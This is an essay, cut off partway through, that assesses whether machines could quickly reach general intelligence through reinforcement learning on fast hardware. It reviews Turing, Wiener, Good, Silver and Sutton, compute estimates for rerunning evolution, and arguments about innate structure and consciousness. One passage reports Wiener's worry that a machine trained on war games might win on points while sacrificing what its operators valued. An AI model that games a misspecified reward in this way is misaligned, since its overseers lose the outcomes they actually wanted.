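# Could machines become intelligent quickly by learning from stored experience on fast hardware?

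## The argument, its history and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve at a task by working through examples or by trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote for every case. Since the first electronic computers, some researchers have argued that such programs could become generally intelligent. A bolder version of the argument is that this could happen soon, because electronic circuits run much faster than nerve cells. A child takes about twenty years to become a competent adult, and a machine learning a thousand times faster could go through the same amount of experience in about a week.

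Laid out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. A learner acquires its intelligence from experience.
2. A machine need not repeat evolution to get there.
3. A machine need not be conscious to get there.
4. A machine can turn stored experience into skill.
5. Electronic hardware gathers experience far faster than living things do.
6. So machine intelligence could arise in a short time.

The claims about evolution and consciousness are only preliminary, since someone could accept both and still expect machines to take centuries to become intelligent. The word "short" in the conclusion depends entirely on the claim about speed, and speed helps only a machine that can also turn its experience into skill. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because they don't specify how much experience intelligence takes. A thousandfold speed-up would let a machine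 get through a thousand years of experience in one year, but if intelligence takes a billion years of experience, the machine would still need a million years.

### The terms

A program's *experience* is what it observes, what it does and what happens next. For a program learning checkers (draughts, in Britain), this means the positions on the board, its moves, its opponent's replies and the result of the game. The program receives the result as a score, called the *reward*, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Learning by trial and error from such a score is called *reinforcement learning*.

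A modern program of this kind usually contains a neural network, a large mathematical function loosely modelled on nerve cells. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights slightly so that moves which led to wins become more likely. After a million games, the network keeps only a compressed trace of them in its weights, not a list of the games.

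*Recall* means using a stored record again when a similar situation arises. The checkers program could keep its old games in a database, look up those with positions similar to the current one, and feed them to the network as extra input. This is called *retrieval*, and it doesn't change the network's weights. In *experience replay*, the program trains again on samples of its stored games, so it can learn from the same game many times.

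Suppose the same program is then trained to play chess. If it learns chess and still plays checkers well, it is capable of *continual learning*. If the chess training overwrites the weights it needs for checkers, the resulting loss of skill is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

Every learner starts with some *innate structure*, such as an animal's genetic endowment or the network layout and game rules that a designer gives a program. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. A program that plays well after ten thousand games is a thousand times more sample-efficient than one that needs ten million.

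The program can play in a *simulator*, a few lines of code that apply the game's rules in place of a wooden board. A simulator can run fast, start over and exist in many copies. The *speed-up* is the number of seconds of experience that one copy of the learner gathers per second of real time. *Parallel copies* are instances of one learner that play at the same time and pool their games. The maximum speed-up depends on how much arithmetic each move takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If choosing a move takes a billion FLOP, a chip that performs a hundred trillion FLOP per second can choose at most a hundred thousand moves per second.

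### The time needed

These terms fit together in one formula:

T = E / (s × k)

T is the time needed, E the experience needed, s the speed-up and k the number of parallel copies. If the checkers program needs ten million games, and a game between two people takes half an hour, then E is five million hours, or about 570 years of continuous play. If one copy finishes a game against itself in 1.8 seconds, s is 1,000. With a hundred copies, k is 100, so T is 5,000,000 / (1,000 × 100), or 50 hours.

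The numbers are invented, and the calculation is easy only because it assumes a value for E. For a board game, an engineer can find E by training a program and then counting the games it played. Nobody has a count like that for general intelligence. For some learners E may not even be finite, since a badly designed program can play forever without getting past the level of a weak amateur.

The formula also applies the same speedup to every hour of experience. Suppose the program must spend just one hour in a hundred playing people at their own pace. Spread over a hundred copies, those 50,000 hours would take 500 hours, ten times as long as the whole original schedule, and faster chips would not shorten that time.

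And k counts in full only if the copies can share what they learn. Identical networks can do this in a way that people cannot, by training one common set of weights on everybody's games. But a hundred copies that all play the same opening gather little more than a single copy would. (Training on the pooled games takes computing time too, which the formula leaves out.)

### Early statements, 1950 to 1965

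The British mathematician Alan Turing arrived at the idea of a learning machine partly by working out how long it would take to write a machine's whole program by hand. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play it satisfactorily. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people could write that much in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, and he wanted a quicker method.

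Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped the programming would be a small task, since a child's brain was presumably like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this search to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the search to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it, while evolution depends on random mutations.

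Turing proposed teaching the machine by what researchers now call reinforcement learning. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. These definitions, he noted, "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", an early form of the claim that a learner need not be conscious. He also recognized that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than their total number allows. A checkers program that learns only from final results gets about one yes-or-no answer per game, which helps to explain why E can run into the millions. To get round the limit on information, Turing proposed a symbolic language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

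Unlike later writers, Turing did not use hardware speed to argue that a machine could be educated quickly. He reckoned that the machine parts corresponding to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells, but he treated that factor as a "margin of safety" to cover losses elsewhere, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said he had taught his own small child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. His argument is weakest where it compares a newborn's brain to a mostly blank notebook. If the brain in fact holds a great deal of mechanism at birth, then writing the child program is most of the job, and even a fast experimenter may have to search for a very long time.

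A year later, Turing (1951) added recall to the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for The '51 Society, a radio programme from the BBC's Manchester studio in which a panel debated a guest's talk. He sketched a machine with both a memory of events and "indexes of experiences". The indexes matter more than the memory, because a complete record of ten million checkers games is useless in the middle of the next game unless something picks out the few that bear on the position. Turing also went further than in 1950, when he had hoped that machines would "eventually compete" with people. Supposing for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, he held that they would not take long to outstrip us once they had started. He gave no date and did not explain how a machine would get good indexes.

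By the end of the 1950s, a checkers program developed at IBM was learning from records of past games. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how such a machine learns in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The machine scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the past games, and adopts the weights that would have correlated best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine was markedly better than its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame.

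Wiener worried that the speed of machines would make them hard to control. He wrote that man and machine "operate on two distinct time scales", so that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has already done it. His article also contains one of the best early objections to the claim that machines could quickly become intelligent by learning from stored experience. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day direct a nuclear war, but nobody could train them on real wars, because enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out". Weapons would also change faster than the experience could accumulate. The machine would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, it might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about. A simulator makes experience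 easy to get, but a machine trained in one learns the simulator's rules, which may differ from those of the real world. This problem doesn't arise in checkers, because the simulated game is the same as the real one.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

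The two men were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was writing about where a machine's purposes come from, and he may well have been right about that for the machines of 1960. Wiener was writing about tactics and pace. A program can pursue exactly the goal its author gave it, using a learning rule he wrote, and still end up with weights that he did not foresee and could not have chosen himself. If the program beats him, some of its skill came from the games and not directly from him. Turing had already found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, when the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. The argument about fast learning does not require a machine to have a will, so Samuel's reply, even if correct, does not refute its premises.

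Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", but also recorded that Wiener had once underestimated computers. In 1952 Wiener had thought that their "spatial inferiority" to the brain would always severely limit them. Samuel wrote that startling growth in their speed and complexity had since made that opinion out of date.

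In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement and be taught much as a child is.

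Good expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980 and thought their pulse rate would likely be about a million times the brain's. He did not conclude that they would think a million times faster, because the brain's cells work at the same time. By the estimate he used, the cortex has about five billion of them, so a machine with this advantage that processed one artificial cell per pulse would run five thousand times slower than the cortex. Good thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", although he allowed that one with reliable components might need less parallelism. People still confuse a chip's clock rate with its speed-up, which also depends on how much of the learner's work the chip does per tick.

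He thought recall the harder problem. A person, he estimated, cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. Finding the right one was where human memory showed its "near magic". Good treated recall as a library search in which clues play the part of index terms. If the clues are independent, each contributes separately to the odds that a memory D is the one wanted:

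log P(D | clues) = log P(D) + the sum of the information that each clue gives about D

A face, a city and a year may each fit hundreds of acquaintances but together fit only one. The clues in real memories are seldom independent, and the number of correction terms needed for their interactions grows quickly. Good thought the brain's skill came largely from how it handles these interactions, and he guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete. He also suggested that the brain might replay the day's most interesting sequences during sleep to consolidate them, which is close to what programmers now do with experience replay.

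One of Good's opinions counts against the argument. He considered a baby's first grasp of the world of objects and sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development, and concluded that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. If he was right, the hard part is the one that evolution spent longest on, and the infant brain is far from the mostly blank notebook that Turing compared it to. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He supported this forecast with only a guess, that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. The forecast failed, but his view that large neural networks were promising has held up much better.

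### The modern statement

The fullest recent version of the argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by imitating enormous quantities of human writing. This has given them a broad range of abilities, but Silver and Sutton think imitation is unlikely to take them past human ability in many important fields. They also argue that useful human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science. They propose that machines learn instead from experience they generate themselves, which improves as the machines do.

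Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs that human mathematicians had produced over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton want to extend this way of learning to everything. Their agents would operate in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and would act through computers and instruments. Reward would come from measurable consequences, such as exam results, heart rate or the strength of a new material, instead of a human rater's opinion. The agents would plan using a learned model of what their actions lead to. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms,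 is already a sufficient foundation.

Silver and Sutton also define learning more broadly than the checkers example suggests. In their definition, a reinforcement learning algorithm may adapt by changing its weights or "in-context", by using feedback in its current input. A system can therefore learn from experience while its weights stay fixed, so stored records count towards its skill whether or not anyone trains it on them.

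The evidence is strongest for problems that resemble the game of checkers. A proof checker, like the rules of a board game, gives immediate, correct results and takes almost no effort to use. Rewards based on heart rates or exam results have none of these properties. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. They think that agents which can use computers and reason in language will now do so, but they only outline how a user's feedback might keep the rewards on target. AlphaProof, though impressive, still worked on closed problems with a precise reward.

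Silver and Sutton weaken the argument when they concede that progress that depends on physical experience is "inherently constrained by the time it takes to execute actions in the real world". A new drug, for example, still needs trials, which take time. They count this constraint as a possible safety benefit because it could naturally limit how fast AI might improve itself. In the formula, s drops to 1 wherever the learner has to wait for real-world events, so only more copies or a smaller E can reduce T.

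## Whether a long evolutionary history is needed

The claim that a machine need not repeat evolution can mean that it doesn't need evolution's *process*, the hundreds of millions of years of mutation and selection. It can also mean that the machine doesn't need evolution's *result*, the structure that animals are born with. The first can be true even if the second is false. A camera needs a lens, as an eye does, but people can make lenses without repeating the evolution of the eye.

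The argument for fast machine intelligence can hold even if machines need plenty of innate structure, as long as engineers have an easier way to get it than rerunning evolution. Turing assumed there was an easier way when he proposed using the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection to search for a good child machine. He didn't estimate how much computation rerunning evolution would take, but later writers have tried.

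### Two arguments from evolution

Optimists about machine intelligence often cite evolution as evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought animal intelligence should give us similar confidence about machine intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce it too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that such statements combine.

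Shulman and Bostrom call one argument the argument from problem difficulty. It holds that evolution produced human intelligence, so doing this was not especially hard for evolution. If it was not hard for a blind process, it can't be extremely difficult for engineers, and engineers usually solve problems of that kind before too long. The weak point is the step from evolution to engineers, because it assumes that engineers are good at finding what blind search finds. That may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than evolution. They also observe that anyone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument, since clever engineers could also solve problems that are extremely difficult for a blind process.

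The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on hardware rather than cleverness. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one, and copies the best with random changes. If computers become fast enough to match the amount of selection in natural evolution, they should be able to produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence. Unlike the argument from problem difficulty, this one depends on a number we can try to estimate.

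### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom start by leaving out most of the history of life. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, and the relevant part of evolution arguably began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. In a simulation of that period, most of the computation goes to measuring how intelligent each candidate brain is. The program has to let the brain develop, learn and act, which means simulating its neurons.

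They therefore count neurons, starting with insects. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total is 10^24. They multiply this by ten to account for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and everything else, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 human neurons in all.

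The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. To run a billion years of evolution in a single year, the computer also has to work 10^9 times faster than life did. Multiplying out the inputs that Shulman and Bostrom give produces these figures:

| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOPS) | Total computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
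| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure is right, but the lower one appears to be a mistake. At the paper's least demanding level of detail, simulating a neuron takes 1 FLOPS, and 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 is 10^34. A total of 10^31 would require a neuron to take only a thousandth of a FLOPS, and no model mentioned in the paper needs so little.

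The correction from 10^31 to 10^34 FLOPS strengthens their conclusion that even a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would make the K computer about 10^15 times faster, bringing it to almost exactly 10^31 FLOPS. Their conclusion therefore only just holds for the printed figure, while the corrected figure leaves a gap of about a factor of a thousand.

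Shulman and Bostrom also list reasons why engineers could produce intelligence with far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection rewards reproduction, which intelligence often hinders because big brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. In a dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of the selection in evolution acted on other things, such as immune systems and parasites adapting to each other. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could avoid much of this, for example by testing candidates directly on a graded series of reasoning problems.

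Nobody knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all we know, and they doubt it would be enough. The estimate is too uncertain to establish whether an evolutionary search is feasible, though it does show that a plain rerun of evolution, without the savings, is infeasible.

The best-known later estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, roughly one that could make the economy grow ten times faster. *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to her draft by the research group Epoch AI, describes the framework as treating computation as a key bottleneck. Cotra used several quantities from biology as guides, or anchors. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the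 computation in animals' nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. With about 10^21 of them alive at any time, each performing about 10^4 FLOPS, the total is 10^25 FLOPS. Over roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) instead gives 10^45, ten thousand times as much.

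People also confuse these totals, which are in FLOP, with the speeds in Shulman and Bostrom's paper, which are in FLOPS (FLOP per second). A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine that runs at 10^34 FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is within a factor of about three of Cotra's total, while the printed low end would be hundreds of times smaller than her total. I wouldn't call the agreement strong confirmation, because a more detailed model of the neuron would raise the estimate by up to ten orders of magnitude.

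Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast, and warned in her forum post *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the total by estimating how much computation the solar energy received by the Earth could have powered. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 at the efficiency of the whole human body. They treat both figures as upper bounds, since most living things presumably process information less efficiently than people do. Their draft is unpolished, but it gives some reason to think that 10^41 FLOP is not far too low an estimate of the computation nervous systems did.

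The estimate may still be far too low for rerunning evolution, because it leaves out the environment, which would also have to be simulated. Ahuja and Schmidt originally meant to extend this objection, which they credit to Nuño Sempere, but they found it hard to make progress. Some rough arithmetic illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the environment gets 10^25 FLOPS, as much as the nervous systems, which doubles the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each ten-metre square gets 2 × 10^12 FLOPS, enough to run a video game like Minecraft. But if the same budget is divided among 10^21 worms, each worm gets only 10,000 FLOPS to simulate everything it touches and smells. Running a separate copy of Minecraft for every worm would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

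Shulman and Bostrom think that such realism is probably unnecessary, and that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, but nobody has evolved general intelligence artificially, so nobody knows how simple the environment can be. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but the robots' physical speed would limit the search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important stages of evolution might then take millions of years to repeat.

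### The selection effect

These calculations all assume that a single rerun of evolution would succeed. If human intelligence was a fluke, most reruns would fail, and the total would have to include them. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth can't by itself show that it evolves easily.

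How to correct for this is an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1 percent after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you consider your room number. Being in one of the first ten rooms is a hundred times likelier after heads, so the odds become even again.

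Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it did. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a firm conclusion about biology from almost no observations, and that objection seems reasonable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence alone doesn't support this conclusion, but we can still learn from facts that our existence didn't guarantee.

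Sophisticated behaviour has evolved outside our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also very intelligent. Observers like us could exist without any of these animals, so their abilities are evidence that evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not wildly improbable. But the common ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once and might have been a fluke. An octopus's kind of intelligence may also be impossible to build up to the human level, just as a chess program is no use for most other tasks.

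The timing of evolution gives further evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets that complete all of them within a habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is:

(t / T)^n

Intelligence took about 4.4 billion years to evolve on Earth, or 80 percent of the roughly 5.5 billion years for which the planet is habitable. With seven hard steps, 21 percent (0.8^7) of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did, compared with about one in five billion with a hundred steps. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

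The formula limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. On the rare planets where a hard step happens in time, we couldn't tell whether it would normally take ten billion years or a trillion. If the origin of neurons was such a step, a faithful rerun of evolution could be hopeless. This matters less for engineers, who can study existing neurons and write simplified versions of them. The evidence about later stages is more encouraging for them, because it counts against a long series of flukes between a worm's brain and a human one.

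### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor ignores evolution and counts only the computation one brain does as it grows up. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 FLOPS, and thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain does roughly 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. This is seventeen orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

AI developers have already used more computation to train a model than a human lifetime involves. According to Alexander, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 two years later. Alexander also cites a growth rate of 3.6 times per year for the computation available for training. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate would give about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, which is equivalent to a couple of hundred human lifetimes but still almost fifteen orders of magnitude less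 than evolution.

PaLM was far less capable than an educated thirty-year-old, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. We can't tell why from this result alone. The brain may do much more than 10^15 FLOPS, the training methods may get less out of each operation than the brain does, or a child may start far ahead because of what evolution put into its brain.

Alexander notes that by 2026 AI systems were doing tasks that take people hours, and that developers had trained them with a tiny fraction of the computation in the evolution anchor. Developers did not have to repeat evolution to give these systems their command of language or their ability to write programs. This is the best evidence for the claim about the process, although it covers only the abilities that machines have acquired.

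Alexander's review was mainly about why Cotra's forecast came out too late. She had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, around the 2050s. He thought her forecasts of spending and chip prices held up well, but that she badly underestimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed an improvement of about 30 percent a year, and Epoch AI's later data showed 200 percent, a tripling. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy. Later research showed that progress is much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this. Recalculating a later version of the model with Epoch AI's numbers gives AGI in 2030.

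That date is still a forecast, so it can't confirm that the anchors were right. Alexander also found that including the evolution anchor hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. But the rate of improvement is relevant to Shulman and Bostrom's question about how much computation cleverness can save. Tripling every year for six years is a gain of about 700 times, but that gain is in training neural networks and doesn't show how much less computation an evolutionary search could need.

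### The case for innate structure

Even if nobody needs to repeat evolution, machines may need something it produced, which Cotra thought might be the ability to learn. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error on the current examples. This procedure treats all examples in much the same way, while a person can reason about what new information implies. Cotra guessed that natural selection had tuned our brains, our attention and even the course of childhood over hundreds of millions of generations to make us efficient learners. She doubted that researchers could write an equally good learning procedure by hand.

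Her proposed substitute was meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a network that has its own, better way of learning new things. This can be expensive, because the trainer has to wait and see how well each version learns. Cotra estimated the cost as:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network uses per second of experience, P is its number of weights, and K and α describe how the number of trials grows with P. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the network is better than another. For a network that learns new video games as quickly as a person, she assumed an hour of play per trial, 10^11 FLOP per second and at least three billion weights. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the result is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

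If evolution took whole generations to separate good learners from bad ones, a natural guess for H is months or years. Cotra's median estimates for training a transformative model ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H, so on this view innate structure would take a very large amount of computation to produce, but still less than repeating evolution. She also gave reasons why H might be shorter. Parents praise a child for brushing their teeth without waiting decades to see whether it was a good idea, and human trainers can likewise reward behaviour that they expect to have good results later.

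The size of the genome limits how much brain structure can be innate. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), while estimates of the useful information in the human genome range from 200 to 800 million bits. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of the brain's connections would be more than a hundred thousand times too long for the genome. Genes can only contain general rules for wiring a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) and argued that animals owe much of their behaviour to such inherited rules and comparatively little to clever learning.

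The bottleneck both weakens and supports the argument for fast learning. If Zador is right, a learner that starts from nothing is a poor model of any animal, and comparisons with a human childhood leave out much of what makes childhood so productive. But 400 million bits is only 50 megabytes, less than many phone apps. To test the idea, Zador and several colleagues later trained a small artificial network to generate the connections of a much larger one, which could then recognize images before any learning of its own. They found these compact rules by ordinary training on a computer, in far less time than evolution takes, although recognizing small images is a long way from general intelligence.

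Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, is far more pessimistic. Raj claims that no general method lets a learner learn efficiently if it starts with no information about its environment. According to Raj, the learner must start with the right strings of bits, and only evolutionary search can supply any that are missing. In Raj's example, a learner that starts with the right 400 million bits can learn as much in 25 years as an average person does, but a population that starts without them needs 170 million years to evolve such a learner.

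The contrast follows almost directly from the assumptions. Each generation consists of about a billion agents, enough to try every combination of 30 new bits, and the best agent becomes the parent of the next generation. Finding 400 million bits therefore takes about 13 million generations. The time needed to test an agent rises from almost nothing to 25 years as the bits accumulate, so the average is 12.5 years. Multiplying the two gives about 170 million years. The 25 years is also an assumption, based on how long people need.

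The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agents live in a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time, 170 million years becomes 170,000. If a designer also supplies 99 percent of the bits, the last four million take about 133,000 generations of nearly 25 years each, or some 3,300 years at the same speed-up. Raj hypothesizes, but does not prove, that blind search is the only way to find the missing bits. Gradient descent may work only because researchers have already chosen a suitable network for it, as a defender of the hypothesis could say, but they found those networks within decades.

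### Human text as a substitute

Raj's model also excludes the way companies build AI systems, because it covers only "unassisted" learning, where nobody gives the learner any information about its environment. A language model gets a great deal of help from the human writing it imitates in pretraining, its first stage of training. In 2025, a public dispute began over whether pretraining can do for a machine what evolution did for animals.

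Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that training on internet text is a crude but practical substitute for evolution. He pointed out that animals don't learn everything from scratch, since a newborn zebra can run soon after birth. Researchers can't rerun the evolution that produced this ability, so they train on internet text instead, which gives a network enough knowledge and skill for reinforcement learning to build on.

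Richard Sutton disagreed. He argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. In his view, text can't count as prior knowledge in the proper sense, because a system without a goal has no standard by which its beliefs could be right or wrong.

The evidence so far partly supports both Karpathy and Sutton. AlphaProof trained on human proofs first and practiced afterwards, which is the sequence Karpathy has in mind. The successor to the original AlphaGo skipped the imitation of human experts and learned from games against itself, which supports Sutton. But a Go program can start from random play because each game takes so little time and computation. A system that began by acting at random in a law firm or a laboratory would learn very slowly. For such work, some kind of head start seems hard to avoid, and text is the easiest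 one to obtain.

A machine that starts by learning from text still depends on evolution, because it learns from people whose brains evolved and who spent their lives gathering the experience they wrote about. The machine's developers don't have to repeat that history, so it adds nothing to the time they need. But the text contains only what people put into words, and nobody has written down most of what the newborn zebra's nervous system does when the animal stands up and runs.

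## Whether intelligence requires consciousness

The argument for fast machine intelligence also assumes that a machine can become intelligent without being conscious. Turing built this assumption into his definitions of reward and punishment, which apply to a machine whether or not it feels anything. Whether he was right depends on what "conscious" means, and people use the word in at least two senses.

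### Two meanings of the word

The philosopher Ned Block drew the usual distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Block admitted that he could not define this without circularity, and that all anyone can do is point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gave speech the least weight because he wanted the definition to include chimpanzees.

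Someone deep in conversation might realize at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. In Block's view, they were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, but became access-conscious of it only at noon, when they could think about it and complain. Many researchers doubt that one ever occurs without the other. But Block mainly argued that people who don't distinguish the two concepts reason badly. He compared them to seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters, who used one word for both heat and temperature. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B, but when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time, B came out hotter.

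If "conscious" means access-conscious, the claim that intelligence doesn't require consciousness is close to false. A checkers program may not need access consciousness, but nobody would call a system generally intelligent if it couldn't apply what it knows to a new problem. This barely weakens the argument for fast machine intelligence, because access depends on how information moves through a system, and engineers can try to build or train a system that has it.

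The claim that intelligence doesn't require consciousness is much more contentious if "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. The claim is then that nothing an intelligent system does requires it to feel anything. If that is false, and feeling depends on something that computers don't have, faster chips won't make them intelligent.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Searle's room

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the best-known early objection in a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949. An introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion that included him and Turing, quotes his complaint that when people say wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could produce a sonnet or a concerto from real feeling, and not "by the chance fall of symbols".

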